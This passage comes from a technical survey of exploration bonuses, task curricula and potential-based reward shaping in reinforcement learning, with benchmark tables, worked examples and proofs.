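| Solaris | 1,793 | 3,025 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,646 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 9,556 | 12,133 | 2,675 | 11,595 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 20,898 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 |
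| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 9,719 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the best bonuses scored more than six times as high as ε-greedy agents, but bonuses gave no such advantage on the other hard games. On Gravitar, ε-greedy beat every bonus. On Freeway, every method scored about 34, and on Pitfall, none scored above zero.

Random network distillation beat ε-greedy exploration in 25 of the 60 games, lost in 34 and tied in one. The pseudo-count bonus shown in the table won in 18, lost in 41 and tied in one. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that either bonus helps in general. NoisyNets beat ε-greedy in 44 games. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that methods that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the full set.

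Neither the tuning nor the length of training seems to explain the bonuses' poor results. Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge could have made the bonus weight λ too large for easier games, but retuning the pseudo-count bonus and random network distillation on five other games barely changed the overall result. For random network distillation, the search selected the same λ as before, 0.00005. Training for 200 million frames could also have been too short, but with a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off and sometimes fell. Only random network distillation improved its score on Montezuma's Revenge.

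A better explanation is that a bonus helps less when the learning algorithm is already strong. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, random network distillation raised PPO's score from almost nothing to 1,859 on Venture and 8,666 on Private Eye. With ε-greedy exploration alone, Rainbow scored 1,592 on Venture and 26,039 on Private Eye. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's memory may be responsible, because it replays rare, informative events more often, so the agent can learn from them without repeated visits.

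The benchmark tests the bonuses by themselves, which is a fair way to compare them but leaves out some of what made the original systems work. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that Burda and colleagues' bonus was tested without the techniques that had been critical to its best results. The scores also don't show why a bonus lowered performance in a given game, since an agent distracted by noise could get the same score as one that explored too much.

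### Five small mazes

To study how a bonus changes an agent's behaviour, researchers need tasks that the agent can often learn without one. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) uses five maps from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the reward is larger if it gets there sooner.

They trained seven variants of a PPO agent, with ten runs of each on each map. One variant had no bonus, and three had a bonus based on state counts, Pathak and colleagues' curiosity method, or max entropy, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action unpredictable. The other three combined these bonuses with Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which adjusts a bonus so that, in theory, it doesn't change the best policy.

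The researchers tuned λ by hand for every map. The values for the variants without GRM were:

| Map | State count | Max entropy | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Empty-16×16 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| FourRooms | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| RedBlueDoors-8×8 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| DoorKey-16×16 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The best λ for the curiosity bonus was 100,000 times larger on one map than on another, although the maps come from the same collection and have similar rewards. A designer who moved the bonus to a new map with its old λ could easily be far off. (Some methods adjust λ automatically during training.)

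The bonuses helped most on maps where an agent must do several things in order. In DoorKey-8×8, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs. All three bonuses led to earlier success, and the state count led to the earliest. In DoorKey-16×16, a larger version of the same task, agents without a bonus never learned to reach the goal. Agents with the state count succeeded in four of ten runs, or six with GRM, and no other variant learned the task. The failures may be due to short training. The paper gives three different training lengths, from 2 million to about 20 million frames, and its listed settings imply about 2 million, compared with 40 million in the study whose design it followed.

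In RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, agents with a state count or curiosity bonus succeeded in all ten runs, while the agent without a bonus succeeded in eight. Max entropy led to a poor policy, and combining GRM with either the state count or max entropy gave seven successes. The curiosity result is weak evidence that curiosity helps, because a λ of one millionth almost removes the bonus. A difference of two successes in ten runs could also be chance.

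The bonuses failed most clearly in FourRooms, where the agent and the goal start in random places in four connected rooms. All three bonuses lowered the average reward, even though extra exploration should help in this task, and of the GRM variants only the one with max entropy avoided a loss. The agents with bonuses also did not visit noticeably more of the map. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the bonuses distracted the agents from finding the goal. Maps of where the agents spent their time support this for max entropy and curiosity, which kept agents searching the first room or the rooms next to it. The language-model rewards and the human-written one described earlier also made agents worse at FourRooms.

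The researchers also measured how far each bonus changed the agent's final behaviour. They ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts per map and counted how often they occupied each square. The divergence between an agent with a bonus and one without is

D = (1/5000) × Σ |S − S′|

where S and S′ are the two agents' counts for a square and the sum covers every square. It is 0 if both agents divide their time in the same way and 2 if they never use the same square. A value of 0.4 means that the agents differ in where they spend 20% of their time.

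| Map | State count | Max entropy | Curiosity | State count with GRM | Max entropy with GRM | Curiosity with GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Empty-16×16 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| RedBlueDoors-8×8 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Agents trained with bonuses clearly behaved differently from the agent without one, but a high divergence doesn't mean worse behaviour. In an empty room with the goal in the opposite corner, one agent can walk along the top wall and then down, while another walks down and then along the bottom. Their divergence is close to 2, although both routes have the same length and differ by at most one turn. The agent without a bonus is also an imperfect standard. On the empty map it sometimes took a less efficient route, while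 max entropy, with a divergence of 0.77, produced a nearly perfect policy. The table doesn't show how much two agents without a bonus differ from each other, so some of the divergence may be ordinary variation between training runs.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that agents with bonuses mostly ended up closer to the best policy than the agent without one, and that the side effects of bonuses may be less serious than other researchers have suggested. They did find that the state-count agents over-explored and still tended to leave the usual route late in training. A bonus that shrinks with each visit should eventually stop causing this, but training ended before that happened.

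## Curricula that order tasks from easy to hard

A curriculum changes the tasks an agent practises on but leaves the task reward unchanged. If each task is only slightly harder than the last, the agent can come across the reward by chance at every stage. The designer then doesn't need to add to the reward, so there is no added reward for the agent to exploit or chase. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) gives "learning from easy missions", by Asada and colleagues, as one of the earliest examples. Their agent started close to its goal in early tasks and farther away in later ones.

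### The corridor in reverse

In the 20-place corridor, moving the start back from the end one place at a time takes about 40 attempts, two for each stage. On average, one of the two fails after a single step and the other succeeds, which takes one step in the first stage and 20 in the last. The total is

20 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 230 steps

The dense reward for the same corridor also needed 230 steps in the worst case, but it required a reward at every place.

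The stages have to be short. If the start moves back five places at a time, each stage takes 32 attempts on average, or 128 for the whole corridor. If it moves back ten at a time, the total is 2,048. The agent also has to learn each stage well before moving on. If it gets each learned choice right 95% of the time, about 19% of attempts at the final stage succeed, compared with only 0.7% if it gets each one right 80% of the time.

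Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, show mathematically why curricula matter more when rewards are sparse. Their agent picks one number per episode and tries to match a target. With a dense reward, the learning time grows only with the logarithm of the initial distance from the target. With a sparse reward, which is close to zero except near the target, it grows roughly as

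e^(d²/2)/d²

where d is the initial distance divided by the effective width of the target. That width depends on how far from the target the reward extends and how widely the agent explores. Moving the agent from d = 4 to d = 6 makes learning nearly 10,000 times slower with the sparse reward. With the dense one, it takes about 11% longer to get within 0.1 of the target.

If the model penalizes effort, doing almost nothing can also become a local optimum, where every small change makes the agent worse off, and an agent that starts nearby never learns to reach the target. Vastola and colleagues found that exploring widely at first and narrowing later could prevent this, but not if the narrowing came too early. The model is very simple, with only one action per episode. It also has no value estimates, and adding them would probably make sparse rewards easier to learn from.

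### Starts that move back from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the backward movement for tasks without an obvious order of places. Their method needs a simulator that can put the agent in any state, one example of a finished state, and a task without irreversible steps. It works as follows:

1. It puts the agent in the finished state and takes short runs of random actions. The states along the way become candidate starts.
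2. It trains the agent from 200 of these starts and 100 from earlier rounds, using the sparse reward.
3. It keeps the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.
4. It takes random actions from those starts to find new ones, and repeats the process.

Florensa and colleagues tested the reverse curriculum on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to either put a tight-fitting ring on a peg or insert and turn a key. An agent trained from the full range of starts succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, essentially only from starts where the task was almost finished. With the reverse curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from many distant starts.

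The method selects starts of medium difficulty, regardless of where the designer wants the agent to begin. This is harmless in the corridor, where there is only one direction to move back from the goal. If the goal were in the middle of a building with a thousand rooms, the agent would learn to reach it from rooms in every direction before it learned to reach it from the intended starting room. Florensa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest steering the starts towards the intended ones.

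### A proposer and a solver

Another approach trains one policy to set tasks for another. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, call the two policies Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the environment can start again from the same state, repeat it. Their rewards are

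R_Bob = −c × t_Bob and R_Alice = c × max(0, t_Bob − t_Alice)

where t is the number of steps each takes and c is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_Bob counts as all the time that Alice left. Suppose c is 1 and an episode lasts 100 steps. A 5-step task that Bob can't do earns Alice 95 − 5 = 90, and a 40-step task that Bob can't do earns 60 − 40 = 20. A task that Bob finishes as fast as Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best by finding the quickest task that Bob can't yet do, and has to find harder ones as Bob improves.

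Neither reward depends on the intended task, so Bob practises that task in separate episodes. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, Bob learned to reach a flag in much less time with this mix of self-play and task episodes than with task episodes alone. In a hallway with 25 places, self-play eventually did as well as a count-based bonus. An Alice that moved at random helped at first but later held Bob back, because it never set long journeys.

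Florensa and colleagues had less success with self-play. In a maze with continuous movement, Bob never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starts. Alice tended to settle on one direction, and if Bob improved faster than she did, all her proposals earned zero, leaving her no reward to learn from. Sukhbaatar and colleagues answered an earlier criticism of this kind by saying it depended on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which they thought unlikely in practice.

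*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained a simulated robot arm through self-play between two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice rearranges objects on a table, and Bob has to reproduce the arrangement from the same starting point. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails, plus 1 for a valid goal. Bob earns 1 point for each object in place and 5 more when all of them are. When Bob fails, it also learns to imitate Alice's actions, which show one way to reach the goal.

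Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack blocks without ever training on those test tasks. An agent that trained directly on them made no progress, and even with hand-designed curricula it never learned to pick up or stack blocks. A curriculum can therefore prepare an agent for tasks that played no part in choosing the training tasks, at least when the two are similar, as they were here. But Bob solved none of the four test tasks without the imitation, so Alice's gradually harder goals were not enough for Bob to learn from the sparse reward alone.

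### Levels that are hard but possible

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) generates whole environments instead of goals. The designer supplies a simulator with adjustable features, such as wall positions in a maze, and a third policy, the builder, sets them. If the builder earned reward whenever the agent failed, it would make mazes with no route to the goal. Placing walls at random tends to make the task too easy, because it rarely produces anything like a maze.

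Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same mazes as the agent in training, the protagonist. The builder and the antagonist maximise an estimate of regret, which is how far the protagonist falls short of the best possible return:

regret ≈ antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The builder's reward is the antagonist's best score on a maze minus the protagonist's average score, and the protagonist tries to minimise this difference. The builder earns nothing from an impossible maze or from one that both agents always solve. If success is worth 1, the antagonist solves a maze at least once and the protagonist solves it 20% of the time, the builder earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Dennis and colleagues report that agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random or purely hostile ones.

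They also prove that if success is worth clearly more than failure, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then minimising the worst-case regret selects such a policy. Those levels would include the intended task, provided the builder can create it. But training may not find that policy. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that the worst regret may be impossible to reduce, and that the builder will then propose only the levels where it occurs. Suppose some mazes have an exit on either the left or the right, with no clue as to which, and the agent has time to try only one side. It can't succeed more than half the time in both versions, so its worst regret stays at 0.5 or more. The agent may also have a regret of 0.3 on ordinary mazes, which it could reduce with practice, but the builder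 will no longer propose those mazes.

### Learning from failed attempts

An agent can also turn its failures into easier tasks. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) trains a policy that receives the goal as an input. After each attempt, the method stores what happened with the original goal, then stores it again with a state the agent actually reached as the goal. In the corridor, an attempt that gets to the fourth place and then fails becomes a successful attempt to reach the fourth place, from which the agent can learn the first three correct choices. The reward stays sparse, and in the paper's experiments the method worked better with this sparse reward than with a shaped one.

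The paper calls this an implicit curriculum, because the substitute goals start with places a random agent can reach and become harder as the agent improves. No selector chooses them for difficulty or relevance to the task. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of reaching the original goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance, so an agent with a distant goal may learn only from failed attempts. The agent may get very good at reaching nearby places without learning to reach the original goal.

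### Selectors that overlook the intended task

Most of these selectors are task-agnostic, so they can leave the intended task out of training altogether. As an example, five tasks can be scored in three common ways, where p is the agent's current success rate on a task. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes learnability, p(1 − p), as a popular alternative to regret. Learning progress is the recent rise in p.

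| Task | Earlier success | Success now | Best possible | p(1 − p) | Learning progress | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned | 30% | 50% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intended task, not yet solved | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

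If the agent has never solved the intended task, learnability and learning progress give that task the same score as an impossible one. Learnability also gives a coin toss the highest possible score forever, which is the noisy-TV problem again. True regret ranks the intended task first, but tied with every other solvable task the agent has never solved, including irrelevant ones.

Calculating true regret requires the best policy, which is usually unknown. PAIRED's estimate for the intended task is zero if neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve it. *TRACED* (2025) describes a later estimate that replaces the best possible return with the highest return observed on the level. This estimate is also zero if no attempt has succeeded. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), it and another common estimate favour levels with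 high success rates in practice. The same paper proposes an estimate that finds harder levels but relies on the agent's predictions of its return. If those predictions are too optimistic, even an unsolvable level can get a high score.

All these methods assume that learning the selected tasks will eventually make the intended one learnable. This is reasonable if the curriculum can expand in only a few directions, or if the designer wants an agent that can handle every task in the collection, but less so if the collection is huge and the designer wants only one particular task done.

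### Aiming the curriculum at one target

The most direct remedy is to include the target in the selector's score. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, do this for an agent with one fixed goal, g\*. For each episode, their method chooses a practice goal g from the states that the agent has already reached, picking the one with the highest value of

α[V(s₀, g) + σ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g\*) + σ(g, g\*)]

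Here s₀ is the start, V(x, y) is minus the estimated number of steps from x to y, and σ measures how much several neural networks disagree about that estimate. The first bracket, like many earlier selectors, favours goals the agent can reach but not yet reliably. The second favours goals that seem close to the target or might turn out to be. The method adjusts α so that the agent reaches about half the goals it chooses.

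Suppose two places are both 30 steps from the start, but one is 60 steps from the target and the other is 90, and all these distances are equally uncertain. The first bracket has the same value for both places. With α = 0.1, the second bracket favors the place closer to the target by 0.9 × 30 = 27.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DISCOVER with selectors that ignore the target, using mazes with two to six dimensions. A maze with ten cells along each side would have 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. The undirected selectors eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed in more than three. DISCOVER succeeded in up to six, although success required reaching the target only 10% of the time within 50 million steps. It also learned faster than the other selectors when controlling a four-legged robot in a maze and an arm that had to move a cube. In the arm task,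 aiming for the target every time, with hindsight relabelling, beat some of the undirected selectors, probably because a cube can go to many irrelevant places.

DISCOVER has to estimate the distance to a target the agent has never reached, using networks trained only on places it has been. If those estimates favor the wrong direction, the curriculum will lead the agent that way. The disagreement term gives the agent some reason to check other directions, but it won't help if all the networks make the same mistake.

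### Moving on too soon

A curriculum that starts episodes near the goal always includes the final steps of the target task, but it can still fail if the start moves away from the goal at the wrong speed. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) gives each variant of a task, such as each combination of object and goal position, its own starting point. The start moves away from the goal when the agent succeeds often and closer to it when the agent fails often. If neither happens for a while, the method tries a harder start.

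They measured success from the intended start, on variants the agent had not trained on. The first two columns of figures give the median success rate at the end of training. The others give the median area under the success curve, where higher values mean the agent succeeded earlier or more often.

| Task | No curriculum, final | Separate pacing, final | Shared schedule, area | Random starts, area | Separate pacing, area |
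|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze Medium | 62% | 63% | 0.559 | 0.407 | 0.559 |
| PointMaze Large | 19% | 30% | 0.230 | 0.137 | 0.245 |
| MultiRoom | 0% | 100% | 0.614 | 0.440 | 0.633 |
| DoorKey | 46% | 95% | 0.000 | 0.363 | 0.300 |
| Lifting an object into the air | 0% | 100% | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.840 |
| Meta-World PickPlace | 2% | 73% | 0.298 | 0.167 | 0.240 |

Starting episodes near the goal clearly helped, but the order of the starts mattered less than the usual argument for curricula suggests. On the lifting task, choosing starts at random from the same set worked almost as well as ordering them, and on DoorKey it worked better. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting the agent experience the later parts of a task.

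The pace mattered most when some variants were much harder than others. Aphale and Singh trained an arm to move objects both to places on the table and to distant points in the air. The arm learned only the table variants with the shared schedules, but learned both kinds with separate pacing. In another test, the arm had to learn to push an object and to place one on a shelf. Its final success rate on the shelf task was 0% with a shared schedule and 61% with separate pacing. Averaging success over both tasks could have hidden this failure.

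Moving starts back towards the goal also protects against forgetting, in which an agent loses early skills while practising later ones. Florensa and colleagues train on old starts for the same reason, and the OpenAI robot's two policies played 20% of their games against earlier versions of each other. In Aphale and Singh's shelf test, a simpler controller that could only make starts harder reached 12%. This result doesn't show how much the agent forgot, since moving on before the agent was ready could also have caused it.

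A curriculum can also order the parts of a reward. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) trains robots in two stages. The first focuses on the task, and the second adds reward terms for how the robot should behave. At one setting of the reward weights, average success on four ManiSkill tasks was 97.6% with the curriculum, compared with 62.1% when all the terms were present from the start. Without the curriculum, agents sometimes exploited the additional terms and never learned the task.

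### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can master every task in its curriculum and still learn a goal its designer didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and receives a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end.

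This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, and the agent lost reward by ignoring the coin. In the training levels, collecting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward, so training did not favour either goal. Making the levels gradually harder would not have helped if the coin had stayed at the end.

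Varying the coin's position in training helped, even when the variation didn't cover the whole level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. A selector based on regret might introduce such variation by itself, since an agent that runs past the coin earns 0 where a better one would earn 10. But the designer still has to let the selector move the coin, and may not think to do so before seeing an agent run past one.

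## When an added signal leaves the best policy unchanged

The agent that stepped back and forth near its goal received a reward for each approach but no penalty for each retreat. Penalizing retreats would help, but the designer then has to decide how large the penalty should be. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general formula for added rewards that never change which policy is best, whatever the task. They also traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that don't fit the formula.

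### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state s a score φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the task reward,

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor in the agent's own return. The theorem states that the policies that are best with F are exactly those that are best without it. The potentials may be badly wrong, as long as they stay within some finite range.

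The proof adds up the shaping along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted to the start, the first N steps are worth

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If the task never ends, γᴺφ(s_N) shrinks to zero and only −φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards makes an exception for two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, and potential-based shaping falls under that exception.

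In the earlier example, the agent starts five steps from a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.99. Let φ be minus the number of steps to the goal. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 now earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back costs 0.95. An agent that repeats the two for ever collects

(1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95)/(1 − 0.99²) = 0.0995/0.0199 = 5

An agent that walks to the goal collects

1.04 + 1.03γ + 1.02γ² + 1.01γ³ + γ⁴ = 5

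Both totals equal −φ(s₀), as the theorem requires, so the goal's own reward decides between them.

| Behaviour | Shaping in the first 5 steps | Shaping in total | Reward from the goal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 5 | 5 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 1.2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stand still | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With the original reward of 1 for each step closer, looping returned 50.3. The new shaping still gives the agent a signal to learn from, because the agent that walks to the goal receives all 5 within five steps, while the others receive most of theirs later.

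Leaving γ out of the formula can change the best policy. Suppose the designer uses φ(s′) − φ(s), and reaching the far end gives a reward of −2 instead of 10, so the agent should stay away. Walking there earns 4.9 in shaping reward minus a discounted penalty of 1.9, for a return of 3.0, while looping returns only 0.5. With γ included, walking returns 3.1 and looping returns 5, which is the correct order.

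### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward can't be written as γφ(s′) − φ(s), then in some task every policy that is optimal with the added reward is suboptimal without it.

To see how such a task arises, suppose that an agent can go from A to C either directly or through B, and that it then stays in C. Potential-based shaping adds up to −φ(A) on both routes. With any other added reward, one route collects Δ more than the other for some choice of states. If the task reward favours the other route by Δ/2, the addition makes that route worse by Δ/2. For example, if the task reward is 0.5 higher for going directly, a bonus of 1 for entering B makes the route through B better by 0.5.

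A designer who doesn't know the task's rewards or how its states connect therefore needs this form for a guarantee, but a particular task may not require it. In the example above, a reward of 1 for each step closer did no harm at γ = 0.9, although it fits no potential. The notes in *Reward Shaping* add that the converse assumes complete transition dynamics, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result in 2022 under weaker assumptions.

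### Shaping as a head start

Potential-based shaping has the same effect on many learning algorithms as changing their first guesses. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. One agent receives the shaping reward. The other receives none, but its initial estimates are higher by φ(s). After each step, both correct their estimate in proportion to an error:

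- With shaping: r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)
- With different initial estimates: r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal. If the agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, so their estimates always differ by φ(s).

On the first step towards the goal, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no task reward, the shaped agent's estimate for stepping forward rises from 0 to 0.52, and the other agent's rises from −5 to −4.48. For both agents, the estimate for stepping forward is now 0.52 higher than the estimates for the untried actions. Since φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect any rule for choosing actions that depends only on the differences between estimates. Wiewiora points out that nearly all the rules in use are of this kind, including ε-greedy exploration.

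If the agent stores its estimates in a table, the designer can therefore skip the shaping and set the initial estimates directly. This is harder with a neural network, so the shaping reward remains a convenient way to supply them.

The equivalence also shows why V\*, the best achievable return from each state, would make a good potential. If φ were exactly V\*, the agent would begin with the correct value for every state. In the example, V\* is 9.61 at distance 5 and 9.70 at distance 4, so a correct step between them would earn a shaped reward of 0 and a step back would earn −0.19. The agent could then recognise a mistake from the immediate reward alone.

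A poor potential can't change the best policy, but it can make the agent slow to find it. Suppose the potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and the agent walks into a dead end that is 3 steps from the goal in a straight line but much further on foot. Standing still earns 0.03 a step, because 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03, while stepping away earns −0.96, so the agent leaves only by chance. If the designer adds 100 to every potential, standing still earns −0.97 a step, and the agent's estimate for standing still falls with each repetition until leaving looks better. In an endless task the two potentials rank all policies in the same way, but the first is equivalent to starting with pessimistic value estimates and the second to starting with optimistic ones. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that an agent with pessimistic initial values may need exponentially many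 steps to find a goal. With optimistic values, and if actions have predictable results, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Some algorithms depend on optimism for their guarantees. R-max, for example, treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to the best possible outcome. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reports an earlier result that potential-based shaping preserves this optimism if the potential φ(s) is at least V\*(s) in every state.

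### When episodes end

The proof relied on γᴺφ(s_N) shrinking to zero. If an episode ends after N steps, that term remains and depends on the final state. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent enters them from a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first state whenever γ is above about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 for the first state and 109.9 for the second.

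The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The shaped rewards in the example then become 0 and 100. The same applies when a time limit ends the episode, though the state it ends in can keep its usual potential in other episodes. An earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't work because the differences in potential can occur one step earlier.

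Adding 100 to every potential was harmless in the endless task, but in a task that ends, the effect depends on the goal's potential. If the goal keeps its potential of 100, an agent that finishes in five steps collects 95.1 more in shaping than an agent that never finishes. If the goal's potential is set to zero, both agents' shaping adds up to −95, even though the shaping of −99 on the last step looks like a punishment for finishing.

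Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task is potential-based shaping with φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. The constant can change the best policy when the agent is able to end the episode, which is why a reward of −1 per step made the maze robot hurry.

Training software can also break the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists reward normalisation among the features of modern systems that affect whether the guarantees hold. Clipping, which limits each reward to a range such as −1 to 1, is a simple example. In the 20-place corridor, with φ as minus the distance to the end, a wrong choice at the last place sends the agent back to the start and should carry a penalty of 18.8. Clipping reduces that penalty to 1. An agent that keeps climbing 19 places and falling back for ever then gets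 a return of about 91, compared with 19 for finishing.

### Why ordinary bonuses lack the guarantee

An exploration bonus usually rewards the agent for being somewhere or seeing something, and no later charge cancels it. If the bonus for each state is b(s), the return gains

b(s₀) + γb(s₁) + γ²b(s₂) + …

This sum depends on which states the agent visits, and the agent's policy determines that.

Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, reward an agent for reaching states that resemble those in an expert's demonstrations. In an appendix, they claim to prove that a bonus that depends only on the state cannot change the best policy. They correctly split each policy's value into a task part and a bonus part, and note that the bonus part depends on how often the policy visits each state. But they then conclude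 that the bonus can't affect the ranking of policies because it doesn't depend on actions, overlooking that policies can differ in how often they visit each state.

A two-state example refutes the claim. The agent starts in state A and at each step can stay or switch states. Each step that begins in state B earns a task reward of 1, each step that begins in A earns a bonus of 2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

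| Policy | Task reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 |
| Move to B and stay there | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 2 + 9 = 11 |

The bonus reverses the order of the policies, although it does not depend directly on the agent's actions, because those actions determine the next state and so the next bonus. The claim that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged would hold only if the agent had no influence over which states it reached. Many task rewards depend only on the state, so the claim would also imply that a designer could add a bonus equal to minus the task reward without changing the best policy, even though every policy would then earn zero and be equally good.

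Malomgré and Simoens give an example that contradicts their own proof. Six states form a line, with a bonus of 1 in each early state and a task reward of 10 at the far end. They warn that an agent may get stuck moving between the early states. At γ = 0.99, doing that forever returns 100, while walking to the end returns less than 14, so getting stuck is the best policy under the combined reward. The body of the paper adds the condition that the bonus decays to zero. The agent is then left with only the task reward, but that would be true of any bonus that decays to zero.

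### Potentials over what the agent knows

Visit counts and prediction errors depend on everything the agent has seen so far, so a potential over its current state can't express them. Devlin and Kudenko took a step towards including them in 2012 by letting φ change during training. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the potential over the agent's whole history h, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards it has met since training began:

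F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) models learning itself as a task. Its states include what the agent knows, and its policies are learning algorithms.

In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. Moving to or from a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. The bush has a 10% chance of offering 150 per step and otherwise offers nothing. At γ = 0.95, eating the weed forever returns 21/0.05 = 420, while trying the bush and going back if it is empty returns about 600 on average. Many common algorithms don't plan for what they may learn, so they value moving to the bush as if the caterpillar would stay there whatever it found. That would return only 280 on average, so the caterpillar never tries the bush.

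Lidayan and colleagues split the best achievable value in any situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing. The value of information is the rest, or how much the agent's experience changes the value of being there. A caterpillar at the bush that has not yet tasted it can expect 637. Once it has found food, it can expect 3,000, of which 637 is opportunity and 2,363 is information. (An empty bush lowers the value to 394, so by this definition bad news has a negative value, even though looking was worthwhile.)

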